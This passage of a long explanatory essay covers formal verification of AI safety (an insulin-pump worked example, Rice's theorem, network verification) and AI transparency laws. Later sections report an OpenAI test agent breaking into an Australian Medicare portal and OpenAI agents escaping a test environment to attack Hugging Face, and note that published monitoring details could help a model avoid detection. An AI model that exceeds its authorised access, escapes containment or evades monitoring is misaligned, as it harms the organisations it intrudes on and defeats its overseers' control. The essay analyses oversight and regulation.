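That is above 70 whatever the starting level, so one line of algebra covers every case. If the level starts at 180, for example, the controller gives 1.6 units and the model predicts that the level will fall by 80, to 100.

Now suppose the patient has been exercising, which makes her more sensitive to insulin, so each unit lowers her glucose by 75 instead of 50. The same 1.6 units lower it by 120, to 60. The proof is correct and the software did exactly what the engineers proved it would do, but the figure of 50 was wrong for her that afternoon.

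Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers this kind of objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as the range of outcomes it allows includes the true one. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. The pump's model could give only a range, with each unit lowering glucose by between 50 and 75 points. The controller must then be safe even if each unit lowers glucose by 75, which limits the dose to just under 1.47 units when the patient starts at 180. If it gives 1.4 units, her glucose ends at 75 after exercise and at 110 after a day on the sofa. Both levels are safe, though the second is 10 points higher than it needed to be.

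A wider range of possible responses to insulin can make a specification impossible to meet. Suppose a unit might lower her glucose by anything from 30 to 120, and her doctors also want the dose to bring her below 130. The pump must give less than 0.92 units to keep her above 70 if the insulin acts strongly, but more than 1.67 units to bring her below 130 if it acts weakly. No dose does both, so no controller that gives a single dose can meet the specification in this model. The engineers would have to learn more about the patient or settle for a weaker requirement.

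Ammann's second defence is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. If the pump starts with half a unit, the original model predicts that the patient's glucose will fall from 180 to 155. If it falls to 142.5 instead, the monitor can detect that the insulin is acting more strongly than expected while glucose is still well above 70. If the monitor waits until the pump has given all 1.6 units, it is too late to take the insulin back. Ammann therefore suggests proving that the main controller never enters a state the backup can't recover from.

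Delays make this harder, because real insulin acts over hours. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) worked on the problem of delays for cars. "Shields" are programs that block a controller's unsafe actions. He designed shields that still work when information about the surroundings arrives late, and tested shields in driving simulators.

### The argument that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further than Dalrymple's group and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They expect such systems to find and exploit every weakness people leave. But even a superhuman system can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They therefore want powerful software to carry a proof that it obeys certain rules, and computer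 chips, drones and laboratory machines to run only software with such a proof.

The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A program of about 300 lines can check proofs in MetaMath, a large library of formal mathematics. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust search for a proof, and then check the proof with a small program they do trust.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only formal proof will work. They rely on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is reasonable for a completely described machine, but the proof could be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system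 is unsafe. The axioms also have to describe the world around the computer, which is where the insulin proof went wrong.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) mainly objects that a proof about software does not guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but it could not guarantee a safe landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

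Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since predicting its effects precisely would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Omohundro replied to the talk, in a comment on Ammann's post, that a DNA synthesis machine only has to check each order against a list approved by a biosafety board. It is much easier to prove that a machine does this, but it leaves the judgement about harm to the board, whereas the 2023 paper called for AI design tools to produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

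Dickson is less fair when he says that advocates are mostly promising zero failure rates. As Agustín Martinez Suñe replied, the specification in guaranteed safe AI can allow a small probability of harm.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The advocates mostly agree, and don't plan to verify the language model itself. In Omohundro's version, the model proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a simple "gatekeeper" program allows the action only if the proof is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope to use neural networks to discover useful methods and then rewrite those methods as ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

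He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a doctor who saw the number 50 in the pump's model could object that it ignores exercise, but she would have trouble finding the same assumption inside a trained neural network. But a person still has to notice the error, because the verifier won't detect it.

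*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This older objection seems less pressing. The pump failed because of ordinary physiology, not a change in physics. Dalrymple's group replies that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them.

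The advocates have also narrowed their claims. Ammann recommends the approach for problems that scientists understand well, such as running an electricity grid, but does not think it is promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. One critic replied that advocates call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that the approach is important, but turn to closed, well-understood problems when arguing that it is feasible. The critic seems to be right about the medical chatbots that patients already use.

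### Why no program can check every program

Some limits would remain even with a perfect world model. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioral property. The theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

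Suppose somebody built a perfect checker for one such property, whether a program ever prints "stay at home". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "stay at home". The new program prints the words only if P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist.

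Rice's theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, including programs that seem designed to defeat it, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Engineers can choose to write programs that are easy to verify. The pump's controller, for example, does one subtraction and one division and then stops, so proving facts about it is easy. A checker can also return "don't know", and a cautious buyer can reject any program that gets that result. This buyer will turn away some safe programs but will never accept an unsafe one, as long as the checker's proofs are sound and the specification is right.

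A neural network that does a fixed number of calculations always finishes, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checker for such networks. The obstacle for these networks is the enormous amount of computing a proof can take.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a further limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Hasan encodes one use of an AI system as a string x, containing the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow, and writes K(x) for its complexity. He considers any fixed proof system that never proves anything false and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently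 large n, he shows, that system cannot prove any statement of the form

"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such statements for ever larger n, a program could list the system's proofs until it found a proof of one of these statements, then print the x in that statement. The program would need to contain only the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes roughly log n digits to write down. For large n, the program would therefore be much shorter than n, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

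Hasan's theorem rules out proving together that a string x complies with a policy and that x has complexity above n. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that the complexity claim is unprovable on its own once n is large enough. The theorem doesn't show, as Hasan concludes, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity, because compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that the pump never gives more than two units, and x contains a million irregular sensor readings followed by a dose of 1.6. The string is very complex, but the checker only has to compare 1.6 with 2. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which his theorem allows.

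Rice's theorem is therefore the main reason a universal checker is impossible, and neither result rules out a system designed to be provable.

### What engineers have managed to prove

Formal verification has had its greatest successes in conventional software. The best known is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan", and a modern AI product depends on vastly more code. Even proofs of this quality rely on assumptions about the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

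For neural networks, researchers usually prove narrow properties, for example that a small change in the input can't change the output much. The pump's dosing rule happens to have the same form as a single artificial neuron, which multiplies its input by a number, adds another and replaces any negative result with zero:

dose = max(0, 0.02 × g − 2).

If the sensor reads 180 but may be off by up to 5 in either direction, the true glucose level is between 175 and 185. Putting both ends of that range into the formula shows that the right dose is between 1.5 and 1.7 units for every level in the range, without testing the levels in between.

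In a larger network, a verifier can pass ranges like these from one layer to the next. The ranges tend to grow, because the simplest method ignores connections between quantities. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the method treats each x as a separate range and produces a range from −1 to 1. After many layers, the range can be too wide to be useful. Better methods keep track of the connections but need more computing.

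In 2017 a group at Stanford verified properties of neural networks, each with 300 neurons, for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Later tools can handle much larger networks, mostly for questions such as whether a slight change to an image can change the label a network gives it. Omohundro is enthusiastic about proof, but he agrees that bounding a network's behaviour this way probably won't be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots.

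Rewriting a network as ordinary code has worked on a very small scale. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network's method into a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has an undisputed specification, unlike medical advice.

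*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) states that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how frontier models, the most capable ones, will behave. The document sets out research priorities and grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Russell and Tegmark, who are both sympathetic to formal proof, helped to plan it.

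AI systems may greatly reduce the work needed to produce proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI program proved 56.5% of a set of theorems from the MetaMath library, and by 2022 a system from Meta had reached 82.6%. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in about a year, and systems have improved a great deal since. If they become as good at proofs about software, verifying something the size of seL4 might no longer take years.

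Nobody has to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one. But the checker doesn't test whether the theorem states the right requirement. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to turn "the patient's glucose must stay above 70" into formal language, and it writes a requirement about the sensor's reading instead of the patient's blood. The proof could pass every check while a faulty sensor reads 90 and the patient loses consciousness. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work will be writing world models and specifications, and finding people able to judge them.

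### Meeting a specification and doing good

The easiest way to meet the pump's original specification is to never give any insulin. In the world model, only insulin lowers glucose, so a patient who starts above 70 stays above 70. The proof is trivial, but a patient who depends on the pump could die without insulin.

Adding an upper limit would fix that, but a pump could keep her glucose between the limits and still wake her with alarms six times a night. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof can settle only the first question, because the second depends on what patients need. The document describes ensuring that meeting a specification leads to outcomes that benefit society as an open research problem.

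Engineers often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can stop tracking real harm once a system optimises for it, as with the robot vacuum cleaner's reward for cleaning up dirt. They also mention assistance games as a source of specifications, but a proof about such a game would still rest on assumptions about how a person's behaviour reflects what she wants.

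The proposal also limits what a specification can express. A system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the system has no reason to keep pushing for more. This makes sense for safety, but it means that a guarantee sets only a minimum. Two pumps could both keep every patient between 70 and 180 while one left patients much healthier than the other, and the proofs would not distinguish them.

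One of the group's examples is an AI system that diagnoses patients and recommends treatment. Its specification calls for precise diagnoses and effective recommendations, and its world model would include a model of the human body. Nobody has such a model, and even if somebody did, it would leave out what patients do with the advice. People in the British chatbot trial often did not use the chatbot's correct suggestions, and a proof that every suggestion was correct would not have changed that.

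A proof of benefit would also need to show how the patient would have fared without the system. For the pump, that means predicting her health on whatever she used before, perhaps injections she had managed well for twenty years. Doctors can estimate the difference by giving the pump to some patients and not to others. Engineers could put the estimate into the world model and derive a theorem from it, but the evidence of benefit would still come from the trial.

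## Transparency bodies and laws, and how they obtain information

Outsiders can't check a proof about an insulin pump unless the manufacturer gives them the world model and the specification. They depend just as much on an AI company for a chatbot's hidden instructions or records of what went wrong in testing.

A transparency body is an organisation that collects, checks, compares or publishes such information. How much it learns depends largely on what reason people have to answer its questions. Some bodies can only ask for information, but a government can order its own departments to describe the AI they use and can refuse to buy from suppliers who won't explain their products. A legislature can make it illegal to withhold an answer or give a false one.

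### Companies that report by choice

The AI Transparency Institute describes itself as an independent non-profit that promotes responsible AI through research, assessment, education and advocacy. It has developed a methodology based on recent EU rules and standards from ISO, the international standards body, and it helps organisations comply with them when introducing AI. Its co-founder and chief executive also belongs to expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, according to the OECD's profile page *Eva Thelisson*.

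These roles let the institute contribute to policy discussions, but public evidence of its effect on AI systems is hard to find. Good evidence would include which organisations it assessed, what faults it found and what those organisations changed as a result. The institute can't make anyone take part, and an organisation that asks for help with compliance has little reason to publish an unflattering result.

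Partnership on AI is a larger non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported it at the start, and its *Transparency and Governance* sets out rules to keep it independent of companies. Their main funding must be a charitable contribution to general running costs, so that a company can't pay for a particular study. The board has equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. Directors approve the overall strategy but don't decide what individual projects conclude.

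These rules make it harder for a company to buy a conclusion, but Partnership on AI still depends on corporate money. Each for-profit partner contributes annually and could stop. The rules govern the organisation's own conduct and don't oblige its partners to report anything about their AI systems.

In 2023, the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers answer a standard questionnaire about matters such as how they identify risks and secure their models, and the OECD publishes the answers under each developer's name. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

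A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD doesn't audit the answers and can't fine a company for a false answer. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that would look bad can decline.

### Governments that list their own algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. In each record, the public body explains what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how it affects decisions and what risks the body has considered. Anyone can read the records on the government's website.

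In February 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central departments. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The requirement is government policy rather than law, so a department that publishes nothing doesn't face a fine. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. The register doesn't list the tools that departments left out, so readers can't tell whether those records cover most of the eligible tools or a small fraction of them.

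Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of their algorithms in September 2020, each with only a handful of entries. Amsterdam's first entries included software for parking checks and a system that helped officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. Entries describe the data a system uses, how it processes the data, its risks and how people oversee it. A flat owner could learn from the register that the city used the holiday rental system, but not why inspectors had visited her home.

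Cities often buy their software, and they can describe it accurately only if the supplier explains it. Amsterdam therefore wrote standard contract terms that require suppliers to provide information about how their algorithms work. A supplier that refuses breaches the contract. These terms give the city power over a firm that needs its business, but much less over a large AI company that doesn't, and none over systems the city never buys.

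### Disclosure as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also give information to businesses that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that make general-purpose models.

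The Act also creates a database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. A rejected applicant could look up who made the hiring system, what it is for and briefly how it works, but not why she was rejected. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, they start on 2 August 2028.

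Regulators also need the expertise to judge whether a company's answers are true. In 2023 the European Commission set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville to provide that expertise for a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines. The Commission can order a platform to hand over data and explain its algorithms, and the centre's scientists help analyse both. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

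California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of certain incidents and quarterly summaries of risks from their internal use of AI.

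SB 53 lets each company decide what safety promises to make. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by honestly describing weak precautions. But the law firm ZwillGen points out that a large developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its published framework. The law can therefore punish a company that breaks an ambitious promise and lies about it, but it has less to enforce against a company that promised very little.

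New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Law | Who reports | What the authority gets | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model makers | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents for the most powerful models | Summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
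| EU AI Act, high-risk database | Makers of high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Registration details | Most entries, but not those on policing and migration | For most companies, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Data and explanations of algorithms on demand | Risk assessments and audit reports | 6% of turnover; 1% for misleading answers |
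| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Incident reports; quarterly summaries on internal use from large developers | Safety framework from large developers; transparency reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incident reports; quarterly summaries on internal use | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, though a company could commit several violations. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). SB 53 gives the state another source of information by forbidding developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Those employees can sue if a developer retaliates.

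### What only the regulator sees

A company may have good reasons not to publish everything. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines the arguments for confidentiality. A detailed description of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid detection. Competitors could learn trade secrets. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might rush to do the same. A company that has to publish every problem it finds may also look less hard for them.

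They recommend publishing a short report and giving a detailed confidential one to regulators or trusted outside experts. This would protect sensitive details, but the public would have to rely on the regulator to read the confidential version and act on it.

California's system gives the public little information about individual incidents. Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, large developers submit their summaries on internal use through a confidential channel. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year. A hospital choosing between two companies' chatbots could learn how many incidents the state had recorded, but not which company had caused them.

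Confidential reports can still make public ones more reliable. Suppose a company tells the public that its staff review every change its AI agents make to important code, but reports confidentially that they review only two-thirds. A regulator with both documents could spot the false statement if it had staff with the time and knowledge to compare them. California's system started slowly. In February 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system, and its website listed contact details for submitting reports, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

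### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, by asking it to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

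Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

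| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
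| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and messages | 157 |

(The Australian government's own figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, because it counts from 18 June, the date in California at the time.)

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which it found during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It then took at least 29 more days to tell Services Australia. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because it runs from when a company discovers an incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was clearly necessary with so many runs to sort through.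 But Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email, and OpenAI could have sent an early warning saying that its investigation was unfinished.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, SB 53's 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, but the law probably didn't cover this incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly committee described as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A further category covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its safety controls, but the published accounts describe an agent that got around the portal's defences. Even if SB 53 had required a report, it would have gone to an emergency office in California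 rather than to Services Australia, which needed the warning.

The government was also slow to pass the warning on. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public cybersecurity tips, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia first rated the incident's impact as low, and the message to the Prime Minister's office came nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the late notice but also said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

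On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests the reason may be OpenAI's "Slow Track" for incidents that affect other organisations, on which it aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Waiting can be sensible, since announcing the Medicare flaw while the portal was still online could have helped other attackers.

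That argument supports keeping the flaw from the public for a while, but not from the agency that had to fix it. By the time OpenAI published its framework, the portal was offline and Australian officials had their own reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The Prime Minister announced the breach a few days later. The details in the table became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

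Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI had called in August for SB 53 to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits this description quite closely. Better monitoring might have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach. To shorten the 29 days that followed, the law would also need a deadline for telling the organisation whose system the model had entered.

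### Models that work inside the company

The agent in the Medicare case was an internal model, and reporting rules are especially vague about such models. Companies increasingly use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next generation. SB 53 requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what companies must disclose about internal use. A company could meet such loosely worded requirements with a few general paragraphs.

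Public documents leave gaps as well. Developers usually describe a model in a "system card" when they release it. If a card covers only how internal models contributed to that release, other research and testing may go unreported. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Their longer list includes how long models work without human direction, how much computing power they use and which employees have access to them. If companies can't answer everything, they suggest starting with these questions:

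- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process for its most advanced models does a human expert review, and how?

A good answer to the first question might have shown, before June, whether OpenAI would notice an agent attacking a website while it was happening or only in a later review.

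However, the proposal's definition of an internal model may not cover the Medicare agent. Charnock and colleagues mean models that do important work for the developer, such as AI research or testing other models. This agent was itself being tested, and its task was to look up medical spending. Charnock and colleagues rejected an older definition, which covers systems available only inside the company, because it misses models that do sensitive internal work but are also sold to the public. The older definition would probably have included the Medicare agent, so a reporting rule that used both would leave fewer gaps.

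Outsiders would also have trouble checking the reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks, but they think it has little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose it. This argument seems more persuasive for public reports than for confidential ones, which far fewer people can compare with later events. They propose giving outsiders more access to internal models. California passed two laws in 2026 to regulate AI auditors and organisations that verify AI systems, according to Mondaq.

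### Taking OpenAI to court

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Under SB 53, an outside group can publicise such a claim, but only the Attorney General can take it to court.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a more serious incident. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the lawsuit alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53, and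 neither requires the state to show that anyone died or was injured. The unfair-competition law also covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of another law can support a claim under it.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

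The case also shows how hard it can be to get information from a company, even with legal powers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence, with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A coalition of 15 states had also demanded information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

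OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. He added that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem.

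No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its lawsuit. Bonta's office said it still didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

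## How much AI companies disclose, and whether disclosure changes conduct

California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to reveal more about its failures, but it can't show how OpenAI compares with its competitors. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT have compared AI companies using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company out of 100. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

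Legislators usually want disclosure because they hope companies will behave better once outsiders can see what they do. The index measures only disclosure, so evidence about conduct has to come from elsewhere, mostly from fields such as food and medicine that have had disclosure rules for decades.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question that the researchers answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 concern how people use the model and how the company supervises that use.

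Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index, publishes each company's answers separately. The center's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a point for naming its methods of acquiring training data. Meta listed public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and data from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. It could have earned more points under other indicators by naming the largest sources of each kind.

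For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion.

Each company then had a week to respond. On average, companies corrected or added to 18.9 answers, and scores rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. This stage corrects mistakes, but it also favours companies that can spare staff to argue their case. Companies can also earn some points without telling the public the fact in question. For example, a company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't know the figure and naming the supplier that does.

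Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, scored 72 and 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The paper gives Meta's score as 31 in one place and 28 in another. The correct figure is 31, because the paper reports that Meta fell 29 points from the previous year's 60, and only 31 produces the published average of 40.69.

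Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclose this and say it did not affect the scores. Readers can partly check this claim, since Stanford CRFM (2025) has published the reports on all 13 companies.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of information:

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
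| Risks considered during development | 9 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | 3 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies have a commercial reason to publish impressive test scores, but disclosing a risk could help someone sue them. Twelve companies published scores for their models' abilities, but none measured and disclosed how much of the test material was already in the training data. This makes the scores weaker evidence of ability, because a chatbot that saw the questions from a medical licensing exam during training might score well on the exam and badly on new questions.

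### Why the average fell by 17 points

Much of the drop from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the index. For 2025, the researchers added 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. Several indicators became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

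| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own reports | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points, to about 49. Within that group, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

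Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to write reports in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, while those whose reports the researchers wrote scored 25. A company that writes its own report can reveal facts that outsiders could never find, such as how it organises its staff, but a company that refuses may also be more secretive in general.

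Wan and colleagues compared the companies that wrote reports with those that did not, using six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or terms of use. Writing a report makes little difference to these indicators. The companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. The companies without reports therefore do seem less transparent, but probably by less than the overall scores suggest.

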